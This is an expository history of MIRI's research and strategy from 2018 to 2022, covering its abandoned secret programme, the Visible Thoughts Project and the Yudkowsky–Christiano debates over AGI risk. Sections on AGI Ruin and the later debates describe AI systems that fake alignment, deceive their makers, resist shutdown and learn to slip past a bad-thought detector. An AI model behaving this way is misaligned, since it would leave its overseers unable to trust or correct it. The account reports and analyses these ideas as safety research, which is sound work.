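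The most concrete sign of progress from 2018 was Soares's solution to the original tiling agents problem, but outsiders never got to check it. The promised paper was not among the notable publications MIRI listed in its 2019 and 2020 reviews. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024), a longtime MIRI researcher, still described tiling agents as his main research programme. He was looking for conditions under which an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. This question is broader than the one Soares said he had solved, so Demski's work on it does not show that the solution was wrong.

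### The December 2020 announcement

MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its researchers kept working on the 2017 programme, but senior staff grew more pessimistic about it. In December, MIRI (2020) announced that its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to looking for more promising approaches.

Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", by which he meant that the project's two leaders, he and Yudkowsky, had too little hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not report that an experiment had refuted the idea or that MIRI had proved it impossible.

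He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the underlying theory. They thought someone might yet rescue the projects, perhaps by correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. But attempting a rescue would leave them less time to look for a better plan. In its newsletter that month, MIRI wrote more mildly of "less concrete progress than we expected" and said it was scaling the work back.

MIRI did not stop for lack of money. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times its 2017 spending. It had estimated $6.8 million, and most of the excess went on relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. By December it had received about $6.4 million in donations that year:

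| Source | Amount received in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 |
| Other contributors | about $1.1 million |

MIRI described its funding as good. It held no winter fundraiser because it preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, roughly what it had been spending, though it did not yet know what its main research would be.

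### Three possible causes

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult, or because the theory was flawed.

An outsider would find these explanations hard to tell apart. Suppose a team tries to write a program that can learn any task a neural network can, using only steps a person can follow. After three years, the program can solve only small puzzles. Perhaps the programmers chose a poor design, and a better team would have a program that translates novels by now. Perhaps the design is sound, but each harder task needs so many new ideas that any team would take decades. Or perhaps translation depends on so many small, tangled steps that no person could follow them, in which case no design would work. All three explanations fit this result, and more than one could be true.

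The best evidence of poor execution would be a second team that took MIRI's ideas further. A record of avoidable mistakes would also help, but neither is public. MIRI did report that many of its researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside. It said they got feedback faster, put more effort into experiments that bore on their main disagreements, and changed direction more often as a result. MIRI named the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest change of direction.

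This suggests MIRI could have tested its ideas faster before 2020. It does not show that faster testing would have saved the programme, since if the ideas were bad, MIRI would only have abandoned them sooner. The researchers also changed their homes, their routines and the colleagues around them all at once, in a year when their leaders were losing hope anyway. They reported how the new arrangement felt, but had no comparison group.

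If the domain was too hard, other capable teams would probably have stalled at the same point, or MIRI would have solved small cases and then needed far more work for each larger one. MIRI published no cases of any size. The limits of GOFAI are some indirect evidence, but only to the extent that MIRI's methods shared its weaknesses, and outsiders could not see those methods.

The clearest evidence of a flaw in the theory would be a proof that part of the plan was impossible, or an experiment that contradicted a definite prediction. MIRI published neither the theory nor any experiments on it. In 2018 Charlie Steiner argued that the plan might rest on a mistake, because any model able to recognise cats will be very complicated. MIRI might have had an answer. Soares and his colleagues, by contrast, still had hope for the theory. They had seen the work, which Steiner had not, but they had also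 developed the theory themselves and spent years on it.

Other researchers could learn little from the failure because they could not examine it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that for some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or how it had succeeded or failed. Someone outside MIRI who wanted to build an alternative to gradient descent in 2021 could find out that MIRI's leaders had lost hope in theirs, but not which designs to avoid.

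Sabien, a MIRI employee who has held several positions there, later wrote that "the research push of 2020/2021" seemed to him "absolutely the right bet", though it resulted in essentially nothing. It is hard to tell whether he meant the programme that was stopped in 2020. He remembered an ambitious project with many people, based on a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing. He stressed that he was giving his own opinion and could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon.

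His description fits the 2017 programme, MIRI's largest research focus for several years, but his dates don't fit well, because MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was turning away from that programme. He may have been thinking of its last year and the attempts to rescue it, or of one of the new experiments that staff were starting, or he may have misremembered the dates. If he did mean the 2017 programme, his point was reasonable, because a bet with a small chance of an enormous payoff can be worth making even though it will probably lose. Judging that bet requires knowing what odds MIRI gave the programme at the start. The nearest thing to a public forecast is Soares's remark in 2018 that none of the researchers expected the work to die soon.

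### Working against a deadline

Soares also argued for stopping because, whatever had gone wrong, the work was moving too slowly given when he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. "The field of AI alignment is working under a deadline", he wrote, so a project that is too slow should be dropped for one with a real chance of finishing in time.

Suppose AGI is fifteen years away and a research programme needs thirty years at its present pace. Its results will come too late, even if the theory is right and the staff are excellent. If the programme needs only ten years, the researchers should probably continue, even though it is slower than they had hoped. Soares didn't say how long he thought AGI would take or how long the programme needed, so nobody outside MIRI could check the calculation. The decision to stop also depends on whether there is something better to do.

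If Taylor's (2021) recollection is right, MIRI's leaders seem to have worried from the beginning of the programme that AGI would arrive soon. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* describes a shift towards earlier forecasts around the start of 2017. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years, and she said that leaders at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came to expect it sooner too. MIRI's leaders may have shortened their forecasts again by 2020, but by then they had also learned how slow their own research was.

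The work was still too slow after MIRI had roughly doubled its research team in two years. This gave its leaders some evidence against their earlier belief that it would speed up as engineers joined. The evidence was not decisive, because some recruits had been there for only a year or so and new researchers take time to become useful.

But MIRI had no better project ready. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from others, and they said their next direction was unlikely to resemble anything popular outside MIRI. They were considering hosting a variety of approaches, committing to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, or carrying ideas from the 2017 programme into later plans in a different form.

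So the leaders were giving up a project they had little hope for before they had found another. That was sensible if they thought looking for a new project was more likely to succeed than trying to rescue the old one. MIRI hedged a little by letting some staff keep trying to rescue it.

### The research that continued

MIRI continued its agent foundations research. In the same review, it named two pieces of public theoretical work as its most interesting of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how you divide up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you can consider.

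Some readers nevertheless thought MIRI was abandoning agent foundations. Bensinger corrected one of them in an online discussion, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the "new research directions" it had taken up in early 2017 and was still pursuing the projects from its earlier agenda. The reader replied that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any attempt to understand agency at a basic level, and had meant only that MIRI was leaving the approach it had thought most promising.

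Bensinger was right about what MIRI had stopped, but the mistake was easy to make because MIRI had described the new programme as another way to pursue deconfusion. Another reader noted that MIRI had talked of "regrouping" and of perhaps committing to an entirely new approach, and inferred that most of its effort would not return to the kind of research it had done before 2017. Bensinger's correction does not rule that out, because MIRI could continue its older research and still put most of its effort elsewhere.

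The 2017 programme was a separate project from the 2014 agenda, although the same people led both and hoped both would clear up the same confusions. Its failure therefore does not count as a failed test of that agenda. MIRI did not claim that agent foundations had succeeded, either. It wrote that it was disappointed with its recent progress towards understanding how to align "AGI-grade optimization".

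### What happened to the staff

MIRI announced that some of the people who had been working on the 2017 programme were leaving, because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the programme, and the rest moved on to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group.

Shlegeris later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an independent alignment organisation. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, described him as leading Redwood's interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

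MIRI was also considering leaving the San Francisco Bay Area for several years, partly because of housing and local government, and partly because so many of its staff had already moved out. Many of its researchers had been surprised by how much they gained from living in a quieter place with a few colleagues. Some compared it to a research retreat, where people seem to have an unusual number of productive conversations.

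### Working in secret

Few people who worked under MIRI's secrecy have described it in public, and the fullest accounts are not about the engineering programme at its height. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, left before it announced its nondisclosure policy and did most of its hiring, so her account is mainly useful for understanding how the secrecy began.

According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive about research as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

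A year after Taylor left, Soares argued that privacy would let MIRI's researchers talk to each other more freely. The rule Taylor describes would have done the opposite, by making it harder for them to find out who was thinking about the same problem. One commenter on her post thought MIRI's secrecy rules were reasonable for an organisation that really had something to hide. Another objected that this rule hid only who was working on a secret project, which is far too little for anyone to reconstruct an idea about AI. MIRI may have relaxed the rule by 2018. In its 2019 review, it described a fairly flat management structure that left researchers to form their own views of the problem.

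In her post, Taylor also described severe mental health problems she had in 2017 and argued that the culture around MIRI and CFAR had contributed to them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, instead blamed the influence of a different social circle, though he said he did not have hard evidence for all his points. Taylor (2021) answered him at length in *Occupational Infohazards*. Neither explanation of what had made people ill would settle whether MIRI had the rule about not asking.

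Soares also replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he thought she had misunderstood him in a few places. For example, she wrote that he often said "we" must carry out a particular plan to save the world. He said he had meant humanity rather than MIRI, and had never been very confident in the plan. He did not cite her description of the secrecy rules as a misunderstanding.

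Abram Demski was at MIRI for much longer, including the years when the 2017 programme grew and ended. His research was mostly on agent foundations, and he published a good deal of it. In 2024 he wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He said people there had always thought "something would happen" if they came up with something good enough, but he never knew what. He still believed that some research should be secret, roughly the kind that would give AI systems dangerous capabilities.

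Demski also thought that secrecy slows research down significantly because researchers miss the feedback they would get from publishing, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had expected the 2018 policy to make research go significantly faster. Demski had worked both in public and in private, and his impression is evidence that it didn't. But he did not compare particular projects or say that secrecy caused the 2017 programme to fail.

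Engineers may also have struggled because they didn't know the purpose of their work. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a conversation between Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon that several of Kwa's teammates later joined, Bird Concept said former MIRI employees had complained that it was difficult to build one piece of a project without knowing what it was for or what trade-offs it involved. Kwa had heard similar complaints. These are second-hand and undated, but they plausibly refer to the 2017 programme, since MIRI hired most of its engineers for it. An engineer who doesn't know what a component is for can check that it meets its specification, but will find it hard to notice that the specification is wrong.

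Kwa's own project came later, from September 2022 to September 2023, and its members discussed its failure and secrecy in unusual detail. Soares loosely mentored a small team trying to understand idealised goal-directed thinking. He talked to them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They usually took up a problem, decided that it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and dropped it after a few days or months.

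The members were trying to learn Soares's way of thinking about AI, not build secret components, but he withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to insights that could speed up capabilities. They needed his approval to share what he did tell them outside the group. They were free to share their own ideas, but it was hard to say which ideas were their own. If Soares suggested an abstract way of looking at one problem and someone used it to solve another, they would need a long conversation about where each part of the solution had come from. Kwa said that this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

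The team members disagreed about how much it mattered. Jeremy Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, and he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the research but felt that he now understood alignment much better. Both considered the project's research output a failure. Kwa could not settle on one cause, even though he had only a single year's work by about six people to explain. He mentioned the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods, the team's difficulty communicating with Soares, and the possibility that there had been nothing to find.

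Kwa did identify one clear drawback to the team keeping to itself. Late in the project, the team talked to Shlegeris, who pointed out many problems with their research and their plan for making it useful. Kwa said there were so many that he would have left earlier if he had known about them.

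## The search for another plan, and the reasons given for pessimism, 2021 to 2022

After MIRI's leaders lost hope in the 2017 programme, they remained pessimistic about everyone else's work. MIRI wrote in December 2020 that the setback "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives".

Losing hope in the 2017 programme did not make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other approaches, because they did not assume that any existing approach would solve alignment. If you know your keys are in one of three coats, not finding them in the first makes each of the others more likely, but that doesn't follow if the keys could be somewhere else. MIRI's leaders had started the programme partly because they already doubted the alternatives, so when they lost hope in it, they lost hope in the main approach they had not already doubted.

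### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million for help with an experiment on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. The hypothesis was that training a model to write down its thoughts as it worked could make it easier to understand. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to test this on a text game in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" replies with what happens next. People would write both sides of the game, along with the dungeon master's thoughts.

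In MIRI's sample, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a distant shout and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. Before writing Lior's reply, the author notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire. Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he worries about the fire and says he hopes Morven isn't about to burn down the academy.

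MIRI hoped that a model trained on such stories would first produce thoughts like these and then use them to write the story. Researchers could test this by checking whether someone who read the thoughts could predict what happened next. They could also change a thought and see whether the story changed to match. For example, if they edited the thoughts so that Lior knew about the zombie, he should warn the player.

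MIRI needed such tests because the training would not constrain the model's internal workings. A model could write sensible notes about Lior and still choose his words by a process the notes left out. MIRI called the project less ambitious than Circuits, in which Chris Olah and his colleagues looked directly at what happens inside neural networks.

Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on an AI system having thoughts people can read. But many other researchers' plans depended on this, and he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how readable modern systems' thoughts could be. They chose stories because language models already wrote English well and because a thoughtful author can often explain why a scene should go a certain way.

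MIRI wanted the dataset to contain ten stories at first and then about a hundred. Each would have around 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need two months to write one. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce a hundred more.

MIRI also hoped the large prize would attract a manager. Soares thought the institute was held back by a shortage of people who could understand one of Yudkowsky's ideas and run a project on it without his constant help. MIRI had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, in case training on it also made models more capable, but the work went too slowly. It decided to go public partly because other people were publishing related results and the likely gain in capabilities seemed modest.

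By January 2022, one team had written part of a story to MIRI's standard. In March 2023, MIRI replaced the $20,000 prizes with a rate of $10 a step for new stories, or about $10,000 for a story of the planned length. MIRI stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that neither the dataset nor the search for someone to build an organisation around it had worked out as MIRI hoped. Machine learning had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful two years later.

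This outcome is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because MIRI did not report training a model on the stories. It is better evidence that Soares was right about the shortage of managers, since MIRI could not get the dataset made in time even with a clear specification and a large budget.

### The discussion of AGI interventions

Two months before announcing the prizes, Yudkowsky had answered questions in an online chat about what people could still do to prevent an AGI catastrophe. Most of the participants were anonymous, even to him, because he wanted to hear what they really thought. MIRI released an edited transcript in November and described it in its *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) as background to a longer series of debates.

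One participant asked Yudkowsky what alignment researchers should work on if he could decide for them. He first answered "I don't know", and said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. People could still hope for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that showed his model of the problem was wrong in some helpful way. He thought preparing for one probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity", because the same efforts would help people use a miracle if it came. He used this phrase for the title of his "Death With Dignity" post the following April.

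Yudkowsky blamed technical difficulty more than a lack of cooperation. Even if the first company to build AGI was careful and limited what its system could do, he expected that another group would be able to build one between three months and two years later, and that eventually some group would be careless. He thought the first company could stop the others only with a very powerful AI system, and he did not think it could align one in time.

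A participant objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't considering cooperation on that scale because he didn't think humanity would ever manage it. His claim that the problem was technical therefore depended on a political judgement.

He was just as gloomy about other alignment researchers. He thought almost all of them avoided the hard problems because they preferred projects that were sure to succeed and produce a publishable paper. His exceptions included Olah and Paul Christiano, a leading prosaic alignment researcher.

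Yudkowsky said that Christiano was trying to have "real foundational ideas, and they're all wrong". One of Christiano's best-known ideas is iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI system, each working on a small part. Engineers then train a new system to give the same answers quickly on its own, use copies of that system as the next helpers, and repeat. Yudkowsky objected in the chat that gradient descent is imperfect, so the quick system would sometimes depart from the slow reasoning it was meant to copy. Even so, he thought something might go right if the field had ten more people like Christiano.

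Yudkowsky said Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He imagined researchers facing a dangerous AGI and having an interesting picture of a pattern in one layer of its network, when they needed to know whether it was plotting to kill them. But he thought Olah was exceptional for working on a path to anything important. Soares wrote that MIRI had said for years that research like Olah's deserved all the money it could use productively.

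Another participant thought Yudkowsky undervalued small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that they probably agreed about what small steps can achieve over decades, and disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. Christiano later agreed, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about understanding the insides of neural networks, and mostly ignorant of the current state of that research.

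### The debate with Richard Ngo

MIRI then published the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, lightly edited logs of debates between Yudkowsky and several other researchers. The series began with Yudkowsky debating the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and Soares moderated.

Yudkowsky again argued that the first people to build AGI must use it to stop later builders. He thought this would take superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because otherwise people could do it now. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*, took this as the starting point for everything that followed.

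Ngo suggested that an AI system might find a plan for this without being dangerous itself. People could describe a hypothetical situation and ask the system for the best way to reach some goal in it. The system would have to reason about the consequences of actions, but it would not choose its answer in order to make anything happen. Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was making related mistakes about this kind of reasoning and about self-improving AI systems, and was relying too heavily on powerful abstractions.

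Yudkowsky thought most of the danger was in the search for the plan. For example, a system might design a molecular machine that no human could have invented. People would have to build the machine to use it, and they might not be able to work out everything it would do. If the search was directed at an outcome they didn't want, following the plan would bring it about.

They can avoid this if they can check a plan that they could not have come up with. Yudkowsky thought they could not check such a plan if it was powerful enough to protect the world. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. This is clearly true of a mathematical proof, where a reader only has to check that each step follows. The molecular machine is harder to check, because an inspector has to think of every important way it might affect the world.

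### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, two months after his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points. He set a low standard for success and said he would accept an AGI system that carried out one huge protective task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He thought alignment was possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what the textbook might contain was max(*x*, 0), a simple function that works much better in neural networks than the complicated ones engineers used for decades. He expected the first AGI builders to have only the alignment equivalent of the older functions.

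The central argument is roughly that engineers have to train an AI system in conditions where its mistakes won't kill everyone. They can shape its behaviour there, but they can't reliably choose or check its aims. Later the system becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, and its abilities carry over to the new conditions better than its good behaviour does. If it then pursues the wrong aims, nobody survives to correct them.

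Each part depends on the others. If engineers could retry after a catastrophe, they would eventually learn how to give a system the right aims, and they might not need a second attempt if they could reliably set those aims during training.

### Whether training shapes aims or only behaviour

The company with the medical network can score the network's answers but not its aims. Yudkowsky described a worse possibility than a network that aims for convincing answers, in which a capable system with quite different aims gives good answers because it knows that people are testing it. He said current machine learning had no general method for giving a system a particular aim or verifying that the system had it.

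Like Soares, he relied mainly on the example of evolution, in which humans did not end up with the goal they were selected for. Christiano thought this was a weak analogy because engineers can shape training on purpose, whereas human motives evolved without a plan. He suggested animal breeding as a better one, since a dog breeder can notice that a puppy is aggressive and breed from a different one.

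Christiano thought that if someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the humans would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of present humans. Such people could do a great deal of alignment research before then.

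But breeders also select for behaviour, and Christiano conceded much of Yudkowsky's premise. He agreed that training a system to maximise a reward does not generally produce a system that wants the reward. He also agreed that, at some level of capability, systems with many different aims would do well in training because doing so helps them keep their influence. He therefore disagreed mainly about how capable a system can become under careful training before the gap between its behaviour and its aims becomes dangerous.

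### Whether abilities carry over better than aims

Yudkowsky thought reality corrects an AI's false beliefs in a way that it does not correct wrong aims. If a medical network has learned that a useless drug cures meningitis, it will make wrong predictions about patients, and training on those errors will push it towards the truth. But if the network has the wrong aim and still answers all the training questions well, there are no errors for training to correct.

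Yudkowsky compared trying to correct a system's aim to teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 while it learns ordinary arithmetic from everything else. The system may answer 555 whenever its trainers ask, but the exception will probably fail on new problems because the rules the system uses everywhere else give 444. He expected a highly capable planner to treat "let people shut you down" as a similar exception, since a planner can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running.

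He again used human history as evidence. People's abilities eventually took them to the Moon, but their motives diverged from the genetic success that evolution had selected for. He concluded that once a system's capabilities start to generalise far, they will generalise further than its alignment.

Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that does not apply to AI training. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans got around this through culture, which lets each generation pass on some of what it knows.

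Pope made a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no similarly large amount of wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training a single large model.

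He did not rule out rapid progress, for instance from AI systems speeding up AI research, but he thought engineers could experiment with that process and that most alignment methods would still work afterwards. He listed eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the methods. Humans made these advances in systems that could not overpower them, so the advances are weak evidence about a system that could.

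Another post, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to Pope's conclusion that forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether. It pointed out that most historical comparisons would fail if people had to discard every case whose exact cause does not recur.

Pope gives a good reason not to expect an AI system to repeat the sudden human jump in ability, but Yudkowsky's point about corrections does not depend on such a jump. Christiano, who also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about sudden gains, agreed that an AI system can learn how the world works more robustly than it can learn to be generally nice. So the premise is more convincing as a claim about which lessons last than as a prediction of a sudden jump.

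### Whether the first critical attempt must succeed

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to succeed the first time. He granted that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expected many of the important problems to appear only later. For example, a system has no real chance to overpower its makers until it is strong enough to do so, and by then a mistake could be fatal.

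A system that pretends to be aligned may hide other problems. Yudkowsky guessed that about half the problems that come with superintelligence would first appear after systems had begun to deceive their makers. Researchers could try to create small versions of these problems in advance, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones correctly, and their solutions would have to work on the real versions.

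Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed. He objected that Yudkowsky often confused this claim with a much stronger one, that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He argued that researchers can build a weak system that deceives its makers, work out how to detect or prevent the deception, and then study the problems that the deception was hiding. If they never solve deception, they may die, but the other hidden problems would then make no difference to the outcome.

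He also doubted that engineers would have to leap from a safe, weak system to a dangerous, strong one. They could keep training the system as it gradually became more intelligent. This would give them more chances to notice trouble, but the system would still eventually become able to defeat them for the first time. They would then learn whether it had been behaving well only because it had no better option.

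One suggestion in the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* was that the two sides mostly differ over how hard it would be to stop partway, at AI systems that can do research on their own but are not yet much more competent than people. Some plans use such systems to help defend against stronger ones. Developers would have to notice when they had reached this level, and then pause there long enough to use the systems.

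### From a hard problem to no plan

Even if every premise is right, the argument does not show that all possible approaches will fail. Yudkowsky's wider conclusion also relied on his judgement of the people working on alignment. He thought the field was making no real progress and would not recognise progress if it happened. He thought giving it a billion dollars would produce mostly "noise". He also wrote that every existing plan failed on his first look at it.

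Christiano agreed that no current plan was very likely to work without major revision. But he thought *AGI Ruin* failed to engage with the most serious proposals, and that Yudkowsky relied too much on MIRI's experience of failure. He also thought Yudkowsky often found a fault in one version of an idea and became pessimistic about every version later researchers might try.

Yudkowsky warned that if engineers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they will partly teach it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. This is a good reason to keep the detector out of training, but engineers could still use it to decide whether to run the finished system. Yudkowsky answered that nobody learns how to build a safe system from a warning about a dangerous one, and that a less careful company might build the dangerous one two years later.

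Christiano summarised the existing approach as learning more about the problem if it turns out to be real and improving the methods along the way. He admitted that a clearer plan would be better if the problem was severe and appeared quickly. Yudkowsky wanted a written plan to exist already, because he did not expect people to survive the failure that would teach them the most.

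## The April 2022 "Death With Dignity" post

Yudkowsky published the post on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was unattainable, he suggested that people help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's chance of survival, so whatever improves that chance also adds dignity. Although "death with dignity" sounds like advice to stop working, most of the post is about how to work on a problem you don't expect to solve.

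### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and "at least knows that it didn't". He gave Christiano's proposals no chance of working in time, and he expected Olah's research to produce a warning at best. In the scenario he described, someone at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reports that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do. Nobody knows, because the research can reveal a possible plot but not how to build a system that won't plot. The managers carry on, since the warning could be wrong and their rivals are close behind.

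He still thought caution at the leading companies would delay disaster only briefly. If DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later. He saved most of his technical argument for another post, *AGI Ruin*.

Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's attempt. Before anyone had tried, nobody could be sure that the real problems were too hard, and he thought it would be much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. This justifies making some attempt, but not the choice of the 2017 programme, which he didn't discuss.

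One of his two reasons for wanting people to continue was about motivation. Doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, so people who work only for a visible improvement may lose heart, but dignity was a goal they could reach.

His other reason, repeated from the 2021 chat, was that the same efforts would prepare people for a "miracle", or positive model violation. He warned readers not to count on one, arguing that when engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they feared rather than reaching its target on half the expected fuel.

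### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after one more bit | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
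| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | about 0.2% |

A graph of the chance of survival against the log odds is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far down on the flat part, where even valuable work hardly changes the chance. The effect of such work is easier to measure in bits. It takes about ten bits to get from 0.1% to 50%, so many small contributions could in principle add up to survival. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, and bad news to make the situation look worse in the meantime.

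The measure also helps people who disagree about the overall chance. One commenter gave the example of picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit brings you about 3.3 bits closer to opening the lock, whether it has three dials or ten, so people who disagree about the number of dials can still agree on how much that digit helped.

Christiano disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims, but he liked the idea of valuing work by how much it raises the log odds of survival. He imagined a major theoretical success that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes raise the log odds of survival by roughly one bit, even though the first halves the estimated risk and the second reduces it by only about 1%.

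### Where bits and survival come apart

Bits can mislead people who are unsure what the chance of survival is. A commenter compared a definite 0.5% chance with an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives a better chance of survival, 0.55% on average. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the definite chance, so someone trying to maximise average bits would turn it down.

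The same person might also avoid finding out the truth. If they think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, their overall estimate is 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits. They expect an average of −8.3 bits once they know which it is, so learning the answer looks like a loss of 0.8 bits even though it makes nobody less safe.

Another commenter pointed out that it makes sense for people who care about survival to favour projects that would help if they are being too pessimistic. In that case humanity is nearer the steep part of the curve, where each bit adds more to the chance of survival. An invented example, not from the post or its comments, shows how much this can matter. Suppose you think it equally likely that you live in a hopeful world, where the chance of survival is 50%, or a grim one, where it is 0.1%. You can fund either a project that helps only in the hopeful world or one that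 helps only in the grim world.

| | Adds 0.1 bit in the hopeful world | Adds 1 bit in the grim world |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in that world | 50% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Expected bits | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain in survival | 0.87 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

The project for the grim world is ten times better in expected bits, but the project for the hopeful world adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival. The two measures favor different projects whenever you give the hopeful world a probability between about 5.5% and 91%. If you are more than about 95% sure that the world is grim, the project for the grim world is better by both measures. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would rarely choose the wrong project here by counting bits, but someone who only half believes him could choose a much worse one.

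The example counts against averaging bits over worlds with different chances of survival, but not against log odds as a scale. You could first combine the two worlds into a single chance of survival, which is about 25%. The project for the hopeful world raises this to 25.9%, and the other project raises it to 25.1%. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so both measures now rank the projects in the same order. Combining the worlds first is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's definition, since he referred to humanity's odds and did not mention averaging. But it makes the measure less convenient, because one bit in the grim world now adds only about 0.004 bits overall, and calculating that figure requires deciding how likely the hopeful world is.

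Yudkowsky replied to the commenter who had raised the problem of gambles. He said that in the long term you aim to maximize the probability of survival itself, and that dignity is a guide for the short term, while that probability is still very low and you expect more opportunities to improve it.

He compared this to betting only part of your money. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of bankrupting you is slightly favourable on average, but if you stake everything ten times in a row, you have about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. If you expect more good bets, it is better to stake a fraction each time and let the gains multiply. In the same way, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival is more valuable if other projects will later double it again.

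The commenter replied that if you expect your log odds of survival to keep rising, your estimate should already be higher. This is right about your overall estimate, which should include any progress you can foresee. But you can still estimate how much lower the chance of survival would be without a particular project, and Yudkowsky defined dignity by that kind of difference.

Yudkowsky seems to have decided how hard to work by the probability of survival rather than by bits of dignity. He wrote that he had fought hardest when that probability seemed to be around 50%, because effort changes it most there. He had partly burned himself out and was now taking some time off.

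### What he told people not to do

Yudkowsky wrote most of the post as answers to imaginary questioners. One has a clever scheme for saving the world and knows there are strong arguments that it can't work. This questioner asks why not act as if the arguments are wrong, since everyone will die anyway if they are right.

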